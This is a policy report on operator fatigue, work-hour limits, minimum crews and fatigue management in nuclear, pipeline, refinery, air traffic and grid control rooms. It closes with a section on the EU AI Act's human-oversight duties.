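The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposal from June, would loosen the rule a little further. It would let plants use alternative limits on work hours for up to 60 days when a storm, an epidemic or a failure of local infrastructure forces staff to stay on site. It would also end plants' yearly reports on how often they waived the limits. The NRC argues that the fall in waivers since 2009 shows that the limits have reduced fatigue. But the number of waivers measures only how often plants exceeded the limits, not how tired people were within them. The Code of Federal Regulations forbids a plant to conclude that someone is fit to work solely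 because their hours were legal.

Pipeline companies have more freedom. The federal rule for oil pipelines, eCFR's *Control room management*, requires each company to set a maximum number of hours but gives no figure. Schedules must leave controllers enough time for eight hours of continuous sleep. In its guidance, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA, 2018), which enforces the rule, considers 65 hours in any seven days and 14 hours in any 24 to be reasonable maximums for round-the-clock work, followed by 35 hours off. A company may depart from these limits if it can show that the risk is no higher. PHMSA also accepts an occasional 18-hour shift when someone has to stay on.

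Refineries have a voluntary fatigue standard, RP 755, which grew out of the Texas City explosion. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) asked the American Petroleum Institute and the steelworkers' union to write it together. The union walked out in 2009 because it had one to three representatives on the committee against 15 to 20 from industry, and the institute published the standard in 2010.

The CSB's *Draft Recommendations Evaluation for Public Comment* (2013) criticized the standard for making most of the essential steps optional, as things that companies "should" do. The standard also allowed seven 12-hour shifts in a row in normal operation and 14 during an outage, although the institute's own technical report linked more than five to reduced safety. The institute reasoned that a good fatigue management system would make up for the longer hours, but the CSB's staff found no evidence that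 it would.

The second edition, in 2019, turned several of the optional steps into requirements and made the riskiest exceptions harder to approve. The union took part this time, and the CSB closed the matter as acceptable in its *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2021). Britain's Health and Safety Executive is stricter. It treats the limits in RP 755 as triggers for a risk assessment and would consider consistently working to them unacceptable.

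Canada's nuclear regulator limits working hours and sets minimum recovery times for people in safety-sensitive jobs. The rules are in REGDOC-2.2.4, a regulatory document that binds a plant once it is part of the plant's licence.

The International Civil Aviation Organization requires countries to regulate air traffic controllers' fatigue but lets each country set its own limits on working hours. In the United States, the FAA employs most controllers and sets their limits through its own orders and its agreement with their union. In *Updated Fatigue Rules*, Whitaker (2024), as head of the agency, ordered longer rest and told staff to explore formal regulations like those that already cover pilots, flight attendants and controllers who work for other employers.

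North America has no binding limit on working hours specific to grid operators. NERC's mandatory standards require operators to be certified and trained but don't cap their hours. US federal labour law requires extra pay for overtime and sets no maximum hours for adults, though some states require a weekly day of rest. Canadian provinces have general limits on working time, with exceptions. Grid companies can set their own limits, but EPRI found that few of the utility worksites it surveyed in 2019 had a fatigue management plan.

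The last column of the table applies each set of limits to the seven consecutive 12-hour nights that the Iranian operators worked.

| American operators | Force of the limits | Main limits | Seven 12-hour nights in a row? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors | Law | 72 hours in 7 days; average of 54 a week or equivalent days off | No |
| Pipelines | Law requires a limit; guidance suggests the number | 65 hours in 7 days | Not under the guidance |
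| Refineries | Voluntary | 7 shifts of 12 hours in a row, 14 in an outage (2010 edition) | Yes, under the 2010 edition |
| FAA controllers | Agency orders and union agreement | 6 days in a row; 10 hours between shifts, 12 around a midnight shift | No |
| Grid | None specific to the job | None | Yes, under federal law |

The console operator at Texas City had worked 29 days in a row. That schedule would have broken the work-hour limits for nuclear reactor operators within the first week. The 2010 refinery standard would have allowed him to work 14 of those days.

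### Longer rest with the same number of people

Evidence that shorter hours reduce errors comes mainly from hospitals. *Safe limits on work hours for the nursing profession* (Scott-Marshall, 2024) summarises a study of trainee doctors that compared a traditional schedule, which included very long shifts, with one that had none. Doctors on the traditional schedule slept 5.8 hours less a week and made 35.9% more serious errors.

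A larger trial by the same lead researcher, published in 2020, had the opposite result. Doctors in six American children's intensive care units made more serious errors on a schedule without 24-hour shifts than on the old one. On the new schedule they looked after about nine patients each instead of about seven, and when the researchers adjusted for the number of patients, the increase in errors disappeared. Shorter shifts had left fewer doctors on duty at a time to do the same work, which seems to have cancelled the benefit of the rest.

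If a control room's desks have to stay open, the total hours are fixed, so a limit on working hours can't reduce the average per person without more staff. PHMSA calculates in a white paper on crew numbers that four crews covering a desk around the clock must average 42 hours a week each. Three crews would average 56, so the nuclear industry's 54-hour limit in effect forbids running a plant with three.

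But that limit takes effect late. In the earlier three-desk room, which needs 15 operators, people would not average 54 hours a week until only about 11 were left, and by then more than a quarter of their hours would be overtime. Older guidance from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Nuclear Power Plant Staff Working Hours*, called for enough operators to cover the shifts "without heavy routine use of overtime", with a normal week of 40 hours. The present rule requires plants only to review once a year whether their staffing is adequate.

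A rule about rest between shifts, by contrast, doesn't reduce anyone's weekly hours. The FAA (2024) agreement with the controllers' union, NATCA, gives controllers ten hours off between shifts and 12 before and after a midnight shift, and limits consecutive overtime assignments. The 2-2-1 schedule described earlier left only eight hours before the midnight shift. A controller who finishes at 15:00 now can't start again before 03:00, so the midnight shift has to move to the following night. The controller still works five shifts, but over an extra day, and the long weekend shrinks from about 80 hours to about 55.

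The rule makes it harder to fill gaps. Before, a supervisor who was one person short at 23:00 could call back someone who had left at 15:00. Now the supervisor has to find someone on a day off, which means overtime. When Whitaker announced the rest periods in April 2024, the controllers' union, NATCA, warned that compulsory overtime to fill holes in the schedule would increase fatigue and make the policy "nothing more than window dressing", as quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *Report cites red flags for fatigue risk among air traffic controllers*. The expert panel that proposed longer rest had already said in its report that even ideal staffing would not remove the fatigue caused by night work.

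Both points can be true. The July 2024 agreement partly addressed the union's point by limiting consecutive overtime. Whitaker had wanted the new rest periods within 90 days, but the agreement delayed them until the schedules negotiated for the following year.

Overtime has not surged since the agreement. The FAA's overtime rate was 7.1% in 2024 and 7.3% in 2025, the first year of schedules under the new terms. The increase is about half a shift per controller a year, and less than the average yearly rise since 2010. So the union's fear looks exaggerated nationally, though overtime could have risen much more at a few short-staffed facilities without moving the average. Facilities may also have filled gaps by combining positions or slowing traffic instead of using overtime. These figures don't measure whether controllers now sleep longer, which was the purpose of the change.

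### Minimum crews

Hour limits protect individual operators, while minimum crew rules set how many qualified people must be present. Regulators either fix the number, as the NRC did for large reactors, or make the company justify its own, as Canada's nuclear regulator does. Canadian plants must work out their minimum staff complement by analysing what people would have to do in an accident and then testing that number in exercises.

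Minimum crew sizes and limits on working hours can conflict. Suppose a reactor's night crew is at the minimum and one operator's relief calls in sick. If she goes home, the crew will be too small, but if she stays, she may exceed the 16-hour limit. American plants can then waive the limit, but the Code of Federal Regulations has rules meant to discourage this. A supervisor must assess her face to face no more than four hours before the extra work begins, and the plant must record why the waiver was necessary. Frequent waivers are good evidence that a plant employs too few people.

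Little direct evidence exists on what the minimum crew size should be. NuScale ran too few simulator tests to settle it, and the FAA did not design its two-controller minimum for a night as busy as LaGuardia's. Managers can also start to treat a minimum as the normal crew, so every absence becomes an emergency.

### How a fatigue risk management system works

Hour limits apply equally to every operator and shift. A fatigue risk management system is meant to identify the shifts and people most at risk and reduce that risk. *Healthcare staff fatigue*, a 2025 paper on hospitals, divides such systems into predictive, proactive and reactive parts.

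In a control room, the predictive part might be a fatigue model that flags the fourth night of a proposed roster as risky from 03:00. The scheduler then shortens the run to three nights or moves planned switching work to the early evening. The proactive part is watching for problems while people work the roster. Operators report how they slept, and supervisors take anyone they see struggling off the desk. The reactive part begins after an error, when investigators ask how long those involved had been awake and whether the roster was to blame, then report their findings to the scheduler.

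PHMSA's guidance is an example of what a regulator might expect in practice. It calls for extra precautions after the first eight hours of a shift, between 02:00 and 06:00, and throughout any night shift after the third in a row. On a shift from 19:00 to 07:00, the precautions would apply from 02:00 to 07:00 on the first three nights and for the whole shift from the fourth night on.

In *How effective are Fatigue Risk Management Systems (FRMS)?*, Sprajcer, Thomas and colleagues (2021) reviewed 231 papers and reports and found few studies of complete systems. They judged that an FRMS is likely to work if managers and staff are committed to it, the workplace culture is suitable and training is provided, but they expected organisations with weak safety cultures or few resources to find one hard to run. They proposed that regulators let organisations choose between tight limits on working hours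 and an FRMS that allows more flexibility.

The choice is sensible only if the company that takes the flexible option can run the system. Companies with understaffed control rooms have the most reason to want longer hours but are the least able to manage them, since relieving a tired operator requires a rested replacement. The CSB's staff saw the same weakness in RP 755, which gave refineries the looser limits whether or not they had a working system. A regulator could avoid this by keeping strict limits in force until a company has shown, with its own sleep and error data, that its system works.

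### Breaks, naps, pay and other measures

Managers can take many measures without waiting for a regulator. Researchers have tested some of them, but mostly in other jobs, and several have little support beyond good reasoning.

| Measure | Best support | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Regular breaks | Laboratory watchkeeping and pooled accident studies | Tested, mostly in other jobs |
| Short naps on night shifts | Small study of air traffic controllers | Tested in a control room |
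| Bright light in break rooms | Study of NASA mission controllers | Tested in a control room |
| Retention pay | Results before and after payments | Used, without a comparison group |
| Hiring ahead of departures | Staffing arithmetic | Recommended |
| Rotation between desks | PHMSA guidance | Recommended, with a known drawback |
| Simulator practice | Accident findings on poor training | Required for some operators, effect on accidents unknown |
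| Support after incidents | Research on staff harmed by their own errors | Recommended, and one common form has failed in trials |
| Power to cut the workload | Accident cases | Recommended |

**Breaks** have the widest support. The pooled accident studies that Scott-Marshall summarises found that a rest break every two hours significantly reduced risk, which agrees with the experiments on long watches. Someone has to take over during each break. If each operator in a three-desk room has half an hour off after every two hours at the desk, a fourth person spends 60% of the shift covering for them. Keeping that person there day and night takes about five more operators, so a room of 15 would need 20. Rooms can manage with fewer if traffic or load is low enough to combine desks during breaks.

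**Naps** are a cheaper remedy. In 2009 Signal and colleagues gave 28 air traffic controllers in New Zealand 40 minutes to nap during night shifts. The controllers slept for only about 18 minutes on average but reacted faster at the end of the shift than on nights without a nap. Short naps also reduce the danger of waking from deep sleep, though a controller still needs time to wake up fully before taking over a desk. Under the American nuclear rule, plants need not count nap time towards an operator's hours, which gives them a reason to provide somewhere to sleep. An operator who naps for two hours may therefore be on site for 18 hours in a day and still be within the 16-hour limit.

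The FAA's expert panel cited a study in which NASA mission controllers who took their breaks in a room with bright, blue-enriched light were more alert and performed better on the night shift. Their work resembles that of grid and reactor operators, so the study is a better guide than most experiments with students.

**Pay** can keep experienced people in the job, but its real cost is easy to underestimate. If the usual 76% of the controllers whom the FAA paid to delay retirement in 2025 would have stayed anyway, the agency spent nearly $130,000 for each extra year of work it gained. That might still be good value when a replacement takes years to train. South Africa's exit figures conflict, so they don't show whether its retention scheme had a lasting effect.

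**Hiring ahead** means accepting a surplus for a while. If 5% of operators in the three-desk room leave each year, half of recruits qualify and training takes three years, managers would need four or five trainees at any time just to replace the operators who leave. Those trainees could easily look like overstaffing to an accountant. But a room that starts hiring only when someone resigns will be short for three years, because training a replacement takes that long.

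PHMSA suggests **rotation between tasks** to relieve the fatigue of doing one thing for too long. But Fallon's training sessions with grid operators showed that rotation makes alarms harder to manage. Rotation would probably work best between desks an operator already knows well, and less well in a room full of newcomers.

The pipeline rule requires companies to train controllers to recognise abnormal conditions, on a simulator or in a tabletop exercise, and to rehearse with everyone who would work together in an emergency. The Marshall spill, in which three shifts accepted the same wrong explanation, is a strong argument for team exercises. Their effectiveness probably depends on what crews rehearse, because an exercise that always ends with the expected fault won't teach anyone to doubt the first explanation.

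**Support after incidents** makes sense if errors can cause burnout as well as result from it, but its form matters. A 2002 Cochrane review by Rose, Bisson and colleagues found that a single session of psychological debriefing after a traumatic event did not prevent post-traumatic stress disorder, and in one trial people who had the session were worse off a year later. Time away from the desk, a colleague to talk to and an investigation that doesn't threaten punishment may do more, but they would also need testing. Whitaker's order on schedule violations took the last approach by ruling out punishment of controllers for past violations.

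An understaffed crew can also protect itself by doing less, as the FAA does when it slows traffic. A grid dispatcher can postpone planned maintenance, and a refinery crew can put off a start-up. Formal authority to cut the workload is not enough. The supervisor at Reagan National could have separated the helicopter position at any time but did not, and Enbridge's controllers did not follow a rule that required them to shut the line down.

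A fixed trigger would leave less to judgement in deciding when to separate positions. If a rule had required the Washington tower to separate them whenever one controller reached ten aircraft, a second person would have taken over the helicopters about 13 minutes before the collision. But the ten-aircraft threshold is easy to choose in hindsight. If traffic reaches that level several times an evening, the tower would need a permanent helicopter controller, and managers would have to find the staff.

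### The AI Act's human overseers

The European Union's AI Act extends the idea of a competent overseer to artificial intelligence. Its strictest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, which include AI used as a safety component in supplying electricity, gas, water or heating. Some control rooms will therefore have to follow both the Act and their own industry's rules.

The company that provides the system must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, stay aware of the temptation to rely on it too much, disregard its output and stop it. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them "the necessary support".

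The Act originally set these duties to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as energy supply and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A more general duty to give staff adequate knowledge of AI has applied since February 2025.

The Act leaves almost all staffing decisions to the user and expressly preserves the user's freedom to organise its own resources. It does not specify how many systems one person may oversee, how long they may do so without a break, or whether they may do so alone at night. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where two competent people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

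Europe's general working-time law fills part of the gap. It limits most employees to an average of 48 hours a week, though countries can let individuals opt out of that limit, and entitles them to 11 hours' rest a day. It doesn't limit the pace of work. A reviewer with good training and full authority could approve an AI agent's requests every 30 seconds for a whole shift without breaking any limit on hours. A court or regulator might decide that "necessary support" in the AI Act includes enough time to check each request, but the Act doesn't define the phrase.

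The American pipeline rule is more specific on this point. At least once a year, a company must examine how much work it directs to each controller and make sure that controllers have enough time to analyse and react to incoming alarms.
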